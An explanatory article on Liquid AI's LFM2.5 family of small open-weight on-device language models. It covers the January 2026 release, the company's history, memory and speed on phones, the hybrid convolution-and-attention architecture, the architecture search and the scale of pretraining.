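# Liquid AI's LFM2.5 on-device open models

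## What did Liquid AI release in January 2026?

Liquid AI, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, released the first five LFM2.5 models on January 5, 2026. LFM2.5 is a family of small AI models that run on the user's own phone, laptop or car instead of on a remote server. LFM stands for Liquid Foundation Model. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to their own tasks. Each of the five has between 1.2 and 1.6 billion parameters, the numbers set during training that make up the model. The models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their parameters.

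Three of the five models work only with text. In the launch post *Introducing LFM2.5*, Liquid AI offers LFM2.5-1.2B-Base ("1.2B" means 1.2 billion parameters) to developers who plan heavy further training, for instance on company data or for a specialist assistant. Base has only been pretrained, so it continues a text but hasn't been trained to follow requests. LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct has been trained to follow requests and suits most uses; the company suggests in-car assistants and office work on a laptop. LFM2.5-1.2B-JP is a chat model for Japanese, which was one of eight languages the previous generation covered.

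The remaining two models accept more than text. LFM2.5-VL-1.6B, the vision-language model, takes images and text and answers in text. Liquid AI tuned it to handle several images at once and prompts in several languages, including Arabic and Korean. LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B accepts speech or text and replies in either. It does the work of the separate speech recogniser, language model and speech synthesiser that many voice assistants chain together.

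Liquid AI released LFM2.5 on the day the chipmaker AMD gave the opening keynote at CES, the electronics fair in Las Vegas. AMD (2026) listed Liquid AI among its partners on stage, along with OpenAI and AstraZeneca. Ramin Hasani, Liquid AI's co-founder and chief executive, spoke for about six minutes with AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su. Rev's transcript, *AMD at CES 2026*, mistakenly attributes Hasani's words to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

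Hasani told the audience that the 1.2B model followed instructions better than DeepSeek's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are far larger. That day's launch post contains no evidence for this. Its main table for the text model compares it only with models of roughly 1 to 1.7 billion parameters from Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba.

Hasani also previewed a successor, LFM3, for later in the year. It would take text, images and sound as input, answer in text or speech in ten languages, and respond to audiovisual input in under a tenth of a second. A staged demonstration showed what such a model might do on an AMD laptop. While a sales manager works on a spreadsheet, an agent (a model that acts through other software) attends a meeting in the manager's place and drafts replies to email. Su asked whether one could trust this agent. "I think," Hasani answered, and then promised that it would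 not "go rogue", since everything ran offline on the device. That is a weak reassurance, because an agent that attends a video call and handles email still acts on the outside world, even if local computation keeps data away from the model's maker. Hasani closed by saying that Liquid AI and Zoom were working to bring these features to Zoom's platform.

### The company and its earlier models

Liquid AI spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023. Its founders had worked there on "liquid neural networks", small networks whose units respond faster or slower depending on their input. In McKinsey's interview *The case for liquid foundation models*, the founders explain that "liquid" meant flexible, and that they tried the networks on robotics, market prediction and health care before turning to generative models. In AMD's *Hack the Edge*, a report on a joint programming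 event, Hasani traces the idea to the dynamics of "worm brains".

Press coverage has emphasized the worm ever since, but the worm explains little about LFM2.5. SiliconANGLE (2024) contrasted the company's first models with the transformer, the standard design behind most chatbots. LFM2.5 descends from a later generation, whose design came from an automated search that tested candidates on the processors of a phone and a laptop, according to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026). The search arrived at a mixture of short convolutions and attention, and attention is the transformer's central component.

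Liquid AI raised $46.6 million in seed money in 2023 and $250 million in December 2024, SiliconANGLE reported. AMD led the second round, joined by OSS Capital, Duke Capital Partners and PagsGroup. McKay reported in *AMD Leads $250M Investment in Liquid AI, Betting on Worm-Inspired AI Architecture* that the round valued the company at $2.3 billion. Verdict described AMD as a strategic partner that would help fit the models to its processors. AMD therefore had a stake in the company it put on stage at CES, and several of the speeds in the launch post come from AMD chips.

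Liquid AI's *News and Updates* page dates the first Liquid Foundation Models to September 30, 2024, and the second generation, LFM2, to July 10, 2025. In a press release carried by Business Wire (2025), Liquid AI called LFM2 the first public demonstration by an American company of clear gains over China's leading small open models, including Alibaba's. LFM2 versions for images and for speech followed within three months.

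LFM2.5 keeps the backbone of LFM2, the main stack of layers that the text, vision and audio models share, but has had more training. Liquid AI raised the amount of pretraining text from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens (the units a model reads and writes, often words or parts of words) and greatly expanded the training that follows pretraining. The audio model also received a new component for turning its output into sound.

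### Size, memory and speed

A model's size matters on a phone because its parameters have to fit in memory alongside the phone's other running software. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 1.2 billion parameters take up about 2.4 gigabytes. Quantization rounds the parameters so that they can be stored in fewer bits. At four bits each, they take up about 0.6 gigabytes. Liquid AI reports that the Instruct model uses 719 megabytes in this form on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. The additional memory holds the numbers used to undo the rounding and working data for the text being processed.

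Rounding every parameter reduces quality, though Liquid AI describes the loss as minimal in its model library, *Liquid Foundation Models*. To check this, developers can download most of the text and vision models at several levels of precision, from four bits to 16, and compare the answers.

A language model has separate speeds for prefill and decode. During prefill, it reads the prompt, and the chip can work on many tokens at once because the whole prompt is there from the start. During decode, it writes its answer one token at a time because each new token depends on those before it, and the chip must fetch the parameters from memory again for each one. Prefill is therefore much faster per token. At the rates in the launch post, the processor of that same Samsung phone needs about three seconds to read a prompt of 1,000 tokens and then a second and a half to write 100. Prefill speed matters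 more for condensing a long report into two lines, while decode speed matters more for writing a long answer to a short question.

Both speeds depend on the chip. A phone or laptop has a central processor (CPU) for general work, usually a graphics processor (GPU), which does many calculations in parallel, and increasingly a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip or part of a chip that runs neural networks at low power. The laptop chips AMD introduced at CES have an NPU rated at 60 trillion operations per second, though AMD's small print describes such ratings as a maximum under optimal conditions. NPUs need specially prepared versions of a model. Two launch partners, AMD and Nexa AI, supplied these for LFM2.5. Nexa AI's software runs models on Qualcomm's NPUs in phones, laptops and industrial devices.

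### Why run a model on the device?

On stage, Hasani gave "privacy, speed, and continuity" as reasons to run models on the device. Prompts that stay on a laptop can't leak from someone else's server, responses don't have to wait for a network, and the model still works offline, such as on an aeroplane. Liquid AI has since put more emphasis on a fourth reason, cost. In the LFM3 announcement, it argued that dozens of agents can run continuously in the background because "tokens are free". There are no fees for those tokens, but generating them still uses electricity.

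Running a model locally does not guarantee privacy. *Liquid AI 發表 LFM2.5 開源模型 助企業建構在地 AI 工作流程* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on a later model in the family, points out that an agent with access to outside tools can still send data off the device. This risk does not apply to an assistant that only summarises files already on the disk. The report advises companies to restrict agents' access to outside tools, protect passwords and other credentials, and require a person's approval before important actions.

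The main thing a user gives up with a small model is knowledge, because storing facts takes parameters. In *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), which announces a model with twenty times as many parameters as the January text models, Liquid AI concedes that larger rivals still do better on tests of knowledge and recommends pairing the model with document retrieval or web search. Search nearly doubled the score of LFM3's 1.7B text model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, from 7.2 to 13.9 percent, but a 9.7B model from Alibaba scored 16.4 percent without any tools. Web search also requires a network connection and gives up some privacy by sending the query to someone else. Retrieval from files on the device avoids both problems, but only helps if the user already has the right files.

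Memory and battery life are the other limits. 何 calls hardware capacity a major constraint and suggests that teams measure memory use and response time on the target device before choosing a model. Neurohive's *LFM2.5-230M* says that a top smartwatch might have enough memory for the smallest model in the family but would have heat and battery problems, and that the chips in earbuds and light bulbs have only a thousandth of the memory needed. A model this small also has fewer uses. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M* recommends the model for extracting data from documents and for simple tool use, and advises against using it for advanced mathematics, coding or creative writing.

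The strongest case for on-device models is therefore for narrow, repeated work on data already on the device. Liquid AI's marketing has moved in that direction. In January Hasani promised "frontier model quality right on a device". By October the company was advertising "specialized intelligence", small models that customers train further for one job.

### The family after January

Liquid AI kept adding to LFM2.5 for nine months. The dates below come from the company, except the date for the June 5 Japanese models, which comes from PR Times' *Liquid AI Releases High-Performance Small Language and Audio Models for Japanese* (2026).

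| Date in 2026 | Release | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 | LFM2.5-1.2B-Base, Instruct and JP; LFM2.5-VL-1.6B; LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B | Text, Japanese, images, speech |
| January 20 | LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | Text, with written-out reasoning before the answer |
| March 31 | LFM2.5-350M | Data extraction and tool use |
| April 8 | LFM2.5-VL-450M | Images, on smaller devices |
| May 28 | LFM2.5-8B-A1B | Text, with more stored knowledge |
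| June 5 | LFM2.5-1.2B-JP-202606; LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B-JP | Revised Japanese text model; Japanese speech |
| June 18 | LFM2.5-Embedding-350M; LFM2.5-ColBERT-350M | Searching documents in many languages |
| June 25 | LFM2.5-230M | Data extraction on very cheap hardware |
| July 28 | LFM2.5-Encoder-230M and 350M | Analysing text without generating any |
| August 4 | LFM2.5-2.6B | Local agents |
| August 12 | LFM2.5-VL-3B | Images, at the family's largest size for vision |
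| October 13 | LFM2.5-24B-A2B | Agents on laptops |
| October 27 | LFM3, six models of about 2B | The next generation |

LFM2.5-8B-A1B has about 8 billion parameters, of which roughly 1 billion are active for any one token, and LFM2.5-24B-A2B has 24 billion, of which about 2 billion are active. Both are mixtures of experts, models that contain many alternative blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few of them. This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need different blocks. At four bits per parameter, the 24B model's parameters take up about 12 gigabytes, which fits on a well-equipped laptop but not on most phones. 何 is therefore mistaken in reporting that the model needs less memory than an ordinary 2B model.

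The amount of training varies across LFM2.5 models. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* repeats January's increase from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens, but the 230M model was trained on 19 trillion and the 24B model on 33 trillion. The 24B model also differs slightly from the January design, with twice the vocabulary and four times the context length of its LFM2 predecessor. In August, Liquid AI also released four-bit versions of its models, trained to tolerate rounding, and small helper models that speed up decoding by drafting several tokens ahead for a main model to check.

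Liquid AI called the 24B model the "largest and final" member of the family. Two weeks later it released LFM3, within the year as Hasani had promised at CES. Hasani had described a single model that would handle every kind of input, but LFM3 is six models built from one base model: one each for text, vision and audio, an "omni" model that takes all three and replies in text or speech, and two that make decisions such as sorting and scoring. The omni model comes closest to what Hasani described.

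The next generation, LFM3, quickly replaced some LFM2.5 models, including LFM2.5-2.6B, which was then about three months old. Liquid AI reports that the LFM3 text model outperforms the 2.6B model with 35 percent fewer parameters. The company's model library no longer lists the 2.6B model or the original Japanese and audio models, but it still lists the January Instruct and vision-language models.

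## How do the models process text, and why does that suit a phone?

LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and stores a vector for each, a list of 2,048 numbers set during training. The model turns a prompt into a sequence of these vectors, one per token, which sixteen layers then revise in turn. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's vector with every entry in the vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities for the next token.

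Each layer has two parts. One carries information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can include information about the noun it refers to. The other, the feed-forward block, processes each token separately. In a standard transformer, attention carries information between tokens in every layer. LFM2.5 uses attention in only six of its 16 layers (the 3rd, 6th, 9th, 11th, 13th and 15th). The other ten use gated short convolutions, which combine each token with the two before it.

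For LFM2.5-1.2B-Base, Liquid AI lists 1.17 billion parameters, ten convolution blocks, six attention blocks and a context length (the most text the model can handle at once) of 32,768 tokens, all unchanged from LFM2-1.2B. The older model's card, *LFM2 1.2B*, puts its exact size at 1,170,340,608 parameters. The dimensions in Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) add up to precisely that number:

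| Part of the model | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 16 feed-forward blocks | 805.3 million | 68.8% |
| 10 convolution blocks | 167.8 million | 14.3% |
| Vocabulary table | 134.2 million | 11.5% |
| 6 attention blocks | 62.9 million | 5.4% |

The remaining 68,000 or so parameters rescale the vectors between steps.

Most of the model therefore consists of feed-forward blocks. Each one expands a token's 2,048 numbers into two sets of 8,192, passes one set through a function that pushes negative numbers towards zero, multiplies the two sets together and shrinks the result back to 2,048. Some configuration files list 12,288 instead of 8,192. Hugging Face, which hosts the models, documents a default setting that adjusts this figure when the software builds the model, and only 8,192 gives the published parameter count.

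Convolutions need less computation and working memory than attention while the model runs, and the savings grow as the text gets longer. They don't make the model smaller, since each convolution block has 16.8 million parameters and each attention block has 10.5 million. Together, the convolution and attention blocks hold only a fifth of the model's parameters.

### Gated short convolutions

A convolution is a weighted sum over neighbouring items, here tokens. The block has four steps. In the equations below, h is the row of vectors that enters the block, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. "Linear" is a learned map that computes each new number as a weighted sum of all the numbers in one token's vector.

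| Equation | What happens |
|---|---|
| (B, C, h̃) = Linear(h) | Each token's vector yields three new vectors of 2,048 numbers |
| y = B ⊙ h̃ | B scales what the token passes on |
| z = Conv(y) | The convolution adds up y for the token and the two before it, with learned weights |
| o = Linear(C ⊙ z) | C scales the sum, and a second linear map produces the output |

B and C are the gates. The model computes them from the tokens, so the text determines how much each token contributes to its neighbours and how much it takes from them. The gates aren't limited to values between zero and one, so they can also amplify a number or reverse its sign.

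The arithmetic is easy to follow in a single channel, meaning one of the 2,048 positions in the vectors, because the convolution never mixes channels. Suppose that a channel's learned weights are 0.5 for the current token, 0.3 for the token before it and 0.2 for the one before that. With invented values for h̃, B and C, four tokens give:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
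| h̃ | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| y = B × h̃ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| z | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C × z | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

For token 4, z is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.9. Token 3 adds nothing to that sum because its B is zero, but its C doubles what it receives from tokens 1 and 2. The layer discards token 2's own sum. Token 1 is too far back to affect token 4. Different words would produce different gates, so the same three weights would give a different mixture. Without gates, the layer would blend every text in the same proportions.

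The convolution takes three multiplications per channel, or 6,144 per token in each layer, however long the text is. Almost all of the block's parameters are in the two linear maps around it. While the model writes an answer, each of these layers needs to keep only the last two values of y in each channel, which takes about 82 kilobytes for all ten layers at 16 bits per value. This is small enough to stay in the fast memory built into a phone's processor, and *LFM2 Technical Report* cites this as a strength of the block on CPUs.

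Convolution layers can't carry information far. Each layer carries it forward by at most two tokens, so ten in a row would cover only the previous 20 tokens, about the length of one sentence. A model built only from these layers could not use a name from the previous paragraph, however well its developers trained it.

### Attention and the KV cache

Attention has no such limit within the context length. In each attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then averages their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match better. This weighted average is the layer's result for the current token. Each weight is proportional to exp(q·k/√64), where q·k is the query and key multiplied number by number and summed, and 64 is the length of each. The model also rotates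 queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that a match can reflect how far apart two tokens are.

Each attention layer in the 1.2B model makes 32 such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. Each head has its own query, but each group of four heads shares a key and a value, so the layer has only eight sets of keys and values. Developers call this grouped-query attention.

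Models need attention for tasks that depend on exact details from much earlier in the text. The *LFM2 Technical Report* cites studies in which models without ordinary attention did worse at finding a fact in a long text, copying a passage or recalling several earlier pairs of items. Some of those models matched transformers at predicting ordinary text, so average prediction quality can hide the problem.

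The cost is memory. To avoid recomputing keys and values for every new token, the model stores them in the KV cache. Eight keys of 64 numbers make 512 numbers, and the values make another 512. At two bytes per number, six attention layers need 6 × 2 × 512 × 2 = 12,288 bytes per token. The table compares this with two hypothetical versions of the model in which all 16 layers use attention:

| Design | Per token | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
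|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B: 6 attention layers, shared keys and values | 12,288 bytes | 50 MB | 403 MB |
| 16 attention layers, shared keys and values | 32,768 bytes | 134 MB | 1.07 GB |
| 16 attention layers, separate keys and values for all 32 heads | 131,072 bytes | 537 MB | 4.29 GB |

At full length, a 1.07-gigabyte cache would need more memory than the model's parameters at four bits each. LFM2.5's 403-megabyte cache is much easier to fit on a phone that is also running a browser and a camera. The smaller cache also speeds up the model, because the chip must read both the cache and the parameters for every token it generates.

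The memory that the convolutions save hardly matters in short conversations. A 1,000-token conversation needs 12 megabytes of cache in LFM2.5 and would need 33 if every layer used attention. Sharing keys and values, which many other developers also do, saves more memory than the convolutions. Sharing cuts the cache to a quarter of its size, while replacing ten attention layers with convolutions cuts it to three eighths.

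Convolutions also reduce the work of reading a long prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains about 500,000 pairs of tokens for each attention head to compare, and a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains about 50 million. Ten of LFM2.5's 16 layers use convolutions instead of these comparisons, so their work grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt.

### How Liquid AI chose the mixture

Liquid AI found this design through an automated search it calls "hardware-in-the-loop", which tested candidates on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra and a laptop with AMD's Ryzen HX 370 chip. Each candidate ran on the CPU with four-bit parameters, using the software that Liquid AI planned to release the models for.

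The candidates varied in the number and order of their layers, the size of their feed-forward blocks and how they carried information between tokens. The methods for carrying information included convolutions of various lengths, full attention and sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens. The search also covered linear attention and state-space layers such as Mamba. Both replace the KV cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates at each token. In the simplest linear attention, the model multiplies the new token's key and value together and adds the result to a running total. The fixed size keeps memory use constant, but old and new information have to share the same limited space.

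Among the candidates were two designs from the company's own "liquid" research, CfC and Liquid-S4. Neither made it into the final model.

Liquid AI compared candidate designs on quality, speed and memory. For quality, it trained each design on the same reference data and ran more than 50 internal tests covering knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics, tool use, several languages and long texts. For speed, it measured the delay before the first token, the rate of reading input and the time per written token, including the slowest 5 percent. For memory, it recorded peak use with contexts of about 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. It discarded designs that exceeded the device budgets, then kept those that no other design could beat on one objective without doing worse on another.

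These direct measurements replaced the proxies used in an earlier prototype, STAR, which were perplexity (how well a model predicts text) for quality and cache size for efficiency. Liquid AI found that neither reliably predicted how well a model did its tasks or how fast it ran on a device. In the company's experience, better measurements mattered much more than the choice of search method.

At every model size it tried, the search favoured many short convolutions with a few attention layers. Adding linear attention, state-space layers or further convolutions did not raise overall quality within the same device budgets, and usually made the model slower or increased its memory use. Liquid AI's explanation is that once a few attention layers handle connections between distant parts of the text, the short convolution seems to supply most of the benefit of linear-attention and state-space blocks.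 Many of these blocks already contain a short convolution, and the search included versions that kept only that part.

### How well does that finding hold up?

Outsiders can't check the finding directly, because the tests were internal and the published account of the search omits the rejected designs' scores and how much training each design received. Averaging 50 tests could also have hidden a small difference in quality.

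Other research supports the idea that short convolutions contribute a lot to a model's performance. Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025) tested a simple version, the Canon layer, which adds a weighted sum of nearby tokens' vectors to each token's vector. Canon layers increased the reasoning depth of one standard kind of transformer two- to fourfold. Even random, untrained weights brought substantial gains, so much of the benefit seems to come from giving each token direct access to its neighbours. The next part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), keeps the short convolution that linear models already have and adds Canon layers at three more points in each layer.

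*Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) comes closer to Liquid AI's explanation. In its experiments, removing the short convolutions from Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, two leading alternatives to attention, made 300-million-parameter models worse at predicting text. Replacing the fixed convolutions with ones whose weights depend on the input improved both models, and the improved Mamba-2 did about as well as the newer Gated DeltaNet with fixed convolutions.

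None of these experiments tested the change Liquid AI made, which was to remove the long-range part and keep only the convolution. They show that short convolutions are valuable, but not whether state-space layers add anything to a model that already has both convolutions and attention.

In *Nemotron-Flash*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used a similar method but reached a different design. They searched for small models that were fast on real hardware and chose a mix of attention, Mamba-2 and DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. When they scaled the competing designs to the same speed, the mix averaged 51.0 percent on eight commonsense reasoning tests, against 50.4 percent for DeltaNet alone and 48.7 percent for sliding-window attention alone.

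This result is weaker evidence against Liquid AI than it first appears. Fu and colleagues measured speed on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, rather than on a phone's CPU. Their search could not have found LFM2's design because none of the three kinds of layer it included was a convolution on its own. It also ranked candidates by perplexity after short training runs, the kind of shortcut that Liquid AI had abandoned. The two searches' results are compatible if the best mixture of layers depends on the chip, and *LFM2 Technical Report* does not claim that its design is optimal for servers, GPUs or NPUs.

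The stronger challenge is that, in Liquid AI's own tests on a Samsung Galaxy S25, LFM2-1.2B slowed more on longer texts than two other models did. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens of text reduced its writing speed by about 20 percent. IBM's Granite-4.0-H-1B, which combines attention with Mamba-2 layers, slowed by only 4 percent. Google's Gemma-3-1B, which uses sliding windows in most of its attention layers, slowed by less than 1 percent.

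LFM2 was still faster than Granite at 4,000 tokens. But if the time per token kept rising at the same rate, Granite would become faster on the phone at about 9,000 tokens, well within LFM2's context length. On the laptop, the same calculation shows LFM2 staying faster past 32,768 tokens. These are rough projections from two measurements per model, since the published timings stop at 4,000 tokens. They suggest that the design suits a phone best for short and medium-length texts, where Liquid AI also reports that its LFM2 models perform best.

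### What LFM3 changed

Later LFM2.5 text models use the same two kinds of layer. The card for *LFM2.5-2.6B* lists 22 convolution blocks and eight attention blocks. For LFM3, Liquid AI ran the search again for agents that work through long contexts. It also expanded the hardware for the search from two devices to 14 combinations of device and software, including two phones, a Raspberry Pi 5 (a cheap single-board computer), Apple and AMD laptops, cloud CPUs, GPUs and Qualcomm's NPU.

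| | LFM2.5-1.2B | LFM3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Total layers | 16 | 24 |
| Gated short convolutions | 10, each covering 3 tokens | 13, each covering 7 tokens |
| Sliding-window attention | None | 5, each covering 256 tokens |
| Global attention | 6 | 6 |
| Reach without global attention | 21 tokens | 1,354 tokens |
| Context length | 32,768 tokens | 256K tokens |

LFM3's five sliding-window layers cover a range between that of the convolutions, which reach a few tokens, and that of global attention, which reaches the whole text. Without using global attention, LFM3 can carry information a few pages, compared with about a sentence in LFM2.5. The sliding-window layers need little memory because the model can discard keys and values more than 256 tokens old. With heads the size of LFM2.5's, all five layers together would need under 3 megabytes, however long the text was.

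The second search partly confirmed the earlier finding. Convolutions still make up more than half of the layers, and the larger model still has only six global attention layers. Liquid AI tried replacing some convolutions with other kinds of layer, and sliding-window attention gave the best balance of quality and speed.

The earlier design was not the best for every purpose, though. The LFM2 search considered and rejected sliding-window attention. Liquid AI changed both the hardware and the intended use before the second search, so either change could explain why that search chose it. The reported speeds suggest that the length of the text made the difference. For its size, LFM3-1.7B is as fast as LFM2-1.2B on short prompts and about 25 percent faster with 8,000 tokens in context.

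Research at Microsoft gives limited support to the choice of sliding windows over linear attention. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, restricted the attention of already trained transformers to the first four tokens in the text and the most recent 60. Without further training, the models kept 99 percent of their average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. That matched or beat almost all the methods that convert a transformer to linear attention, even though those methods need extra training. The comparison covers only converted models, so it doesn't show which kind of layer works better in a model trained from scratch with some global attention, as LFM3 was.

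The same experiments show why LFM3 still needs its global layers. When Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues had the restricted models write out solutions to school mathematics problems, the models performed very badly with a 64-token window. The score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, fell from 75.6 percent to zero, and widening the window to 512 tokens raised it only to 41.7 percent.

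LFM3 also gives each attention head a gate that can shut off the head's output when it isn't useful. In the global layers, half of each head no longer encodes position, which lets the model match content regardless of distance. Liquid AI kept such changes only where they improved quality without slowing the model much. The company changed the training data and methods at the same time, so it is unclear how much the architecture contributed to LFM3's higher scores.

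Global attention still needs a lot of memory at the context lengths LFM3 allows. If LFM3's attention heads are the same size as LFM2.5's, filling the 256K-token context would take about 3.2 gigabytes of cache at 16 bits per number, roughly three times the space the text model's parameters occupy at four bits.

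## How were the text models trained?

Since LFM2.5-1.2B kept the design of LFM2-1.2B, any difference in ability between them comes from training. *LFM2 Technical Report*, published in December 2025, describes LFM2's training in detail, but Liquid AI has disclosed much less about LFM2.5. The LFM2.5 launch post gives the amount of pretraining text and names three further kinds of training used for the Instruct model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference alignment, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt.

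| | LFM2-1.2B | LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 trillion tokens | 28 trillion tokens |
| Text mixture | 75% English, 20% other languages, 5% code | Undisclosed |
| Teacher model | LFM1-7B | Undisclosed |
| Mid-training | 1 trillion better tokens, with longer texts | Undisclosed |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.39 million examples | Yes, data undisclosed |
| Preference alignment | About 700,000 conversations | Yes, method undisclosed |
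| Reinforcement learning | None described | Yes, in several stages |
| Merging | Several methods tried | Undisclosed |

Nobody outside Liquid AI knows how much of the older recipe still applies to the right-hand column. It is also unclear whether the company continued LFM2's pretraining run or started again. Continuing is plausible, since the company had already extended LFM2-350M's training to 25 trillion tokens to build a document-search model. The model card for LFM2.5-1.2B-Base adds only a knowledge cutoff of mid-2024, and the one technical report it cites is LFM2's.

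The best clue to how Instruct was trained comes from a sibling that Liquid AI built from the same Base model and released two weeks later. *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes preference pairs and repeated merging, both of which the company had used for LFM2, and the addition of written-out reasoning to the mid-training data. Instruct probably shares some of this, but the recipe changed across the family. For *LFM2.5-2.6B*, released in August, Liquid AI followed supervised fine-tuning with distillation from specialised teacher models and reinforcement learning for agents.

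### 28 trillion tokens in proportion

Liquid AI pretrained LFM2.5-1.2B on about 24,000 tokens per parameter, 1,200 times the usual guideline of 20. That guideline comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. It recommends about 23 billion tokens for a model of this size.

Ratios far above 20 are now normal for small models. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The token counts that Liquid AI collected for LFM2's rivals give the following ratios:

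| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 trillion | 7,500 |
| LFM2-1.2B, with mid-training | 11 trillion | 9,400 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36 trillion | 21,000 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 28 trillion | 24,000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 60,000 |

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. The total is 6 × 1.17 billion parameters × 28 trillion tokens, or about 2 × 10²³ operations. This estimate excludes attention's comparisons between tokens, all training after pretraining, and the computation used to run any teacher model.

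Under the Chinchilla rule, the best use of the same computation would be to train a model with about 40 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. That model should predict text better, but it would need 20 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and about 35 times as much computation for every token it generated. The rule considers only the computation for training, which happens once, and leaves out the computation needed each time someone uses the model. A phone can't run the larger model at all. Once memory has fixed a model's size, the developer only has to find out whether training on more text still improves it.

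Chinchilla's formula for prediction error helps to answer that:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. More text shrinks only the last term, and each additional token shrinks it by less. If β were 0.3, for example, going from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens would reduce that term by about 27 percent. The middle term, which reflects the model's limited size, would not change.

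Recent experiments also support training small models heavily. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave models of different sizes equal computation for training and equal computation for answering, so smaller models could make more attempts at each question. On all eight tasks, the best heavily trained small model beat the best model near the Chinchilla ratio. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for a 455-million-parameter model.

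The scoring explains much of that gap. A model succeeded if any of its attempts was right, and the smaller model had about 27 attempts while the larger had two. This scoring suits tasks where a program can pick out the correct answer, such as code with tests, but it is little guide to how well an assistant performs when it answers only once. The comparison also covered only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

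It is unknown how much the extra 18 trillion training tokens improved LFM2.5. LFM2-1.2B scored 19.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across many subjects, and LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct scored 44.4 percent. But Liquid AI also changed the later training, and the launch post has no scores for the Base model that would separate the effects of the two changes.

### Can a model have too much pretraining?

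Longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the open model OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, later copies were always better. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 percent worse on several standard tests than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and only as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

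Springer and colleagues explain this as growing fragility. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of much smaller models, the damage increased with the length of pretraining and eventually outweighed the gains from the extra text. They did not see the decline in a 7B model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B and about 24,000 for LFM2.5-1.2B.

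*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) suggests that the real cause may be the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, rather than the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, and the paper argues that this makes small changes to the model's parameters more harmful. Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of about 1B parameters at different learning rates. Among versions that fitted the new data equally well, those trained at lower rates kept more of their general ability. LFM2's mid-training lowered the learning rate faster than usual, so the concern applies to Liquid AI's recipe. Anyone fine-tuning Base therefore has a reason to start with a low rate.

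In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, small, heavily trained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning. The best number of tokens per parameter fell somewhat but stayed well above 20.

*Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (Saidzoda, Maxudov and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of how an outside team adapted LFM2.5-2.6B-Base to Tajik, a language that Liquid AI's models don't officially cover. Liquid AI had pretrained the base model on about 13,000 tokens per parameter. The team continued pretraining on 1.5 million Tajik web documents, then fine-tuned the model to call software tools in Tajik and English. The share of Tajik requests that produced exactly the right tool call rose from 20.7 to 64.1 percent.

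After training on the web text alone, the model produced no valid tool calls in either language, and only the fine-tuning restored the skill. Its score on MMLU, an English knowledge test, fell from 60.8 to 52.5 percent. It also became worse at recognising when no available tool suited the request. So a heavily pretrained LFM2.5 model can learn a new task, but it forgets some of what it knew. The experiment didn't include a version with less pretraining, so it can't show whether the long pretraining made the forgetting worse. The team also garbled some of the Tajik data by decoding it with the wrong vocabulary.

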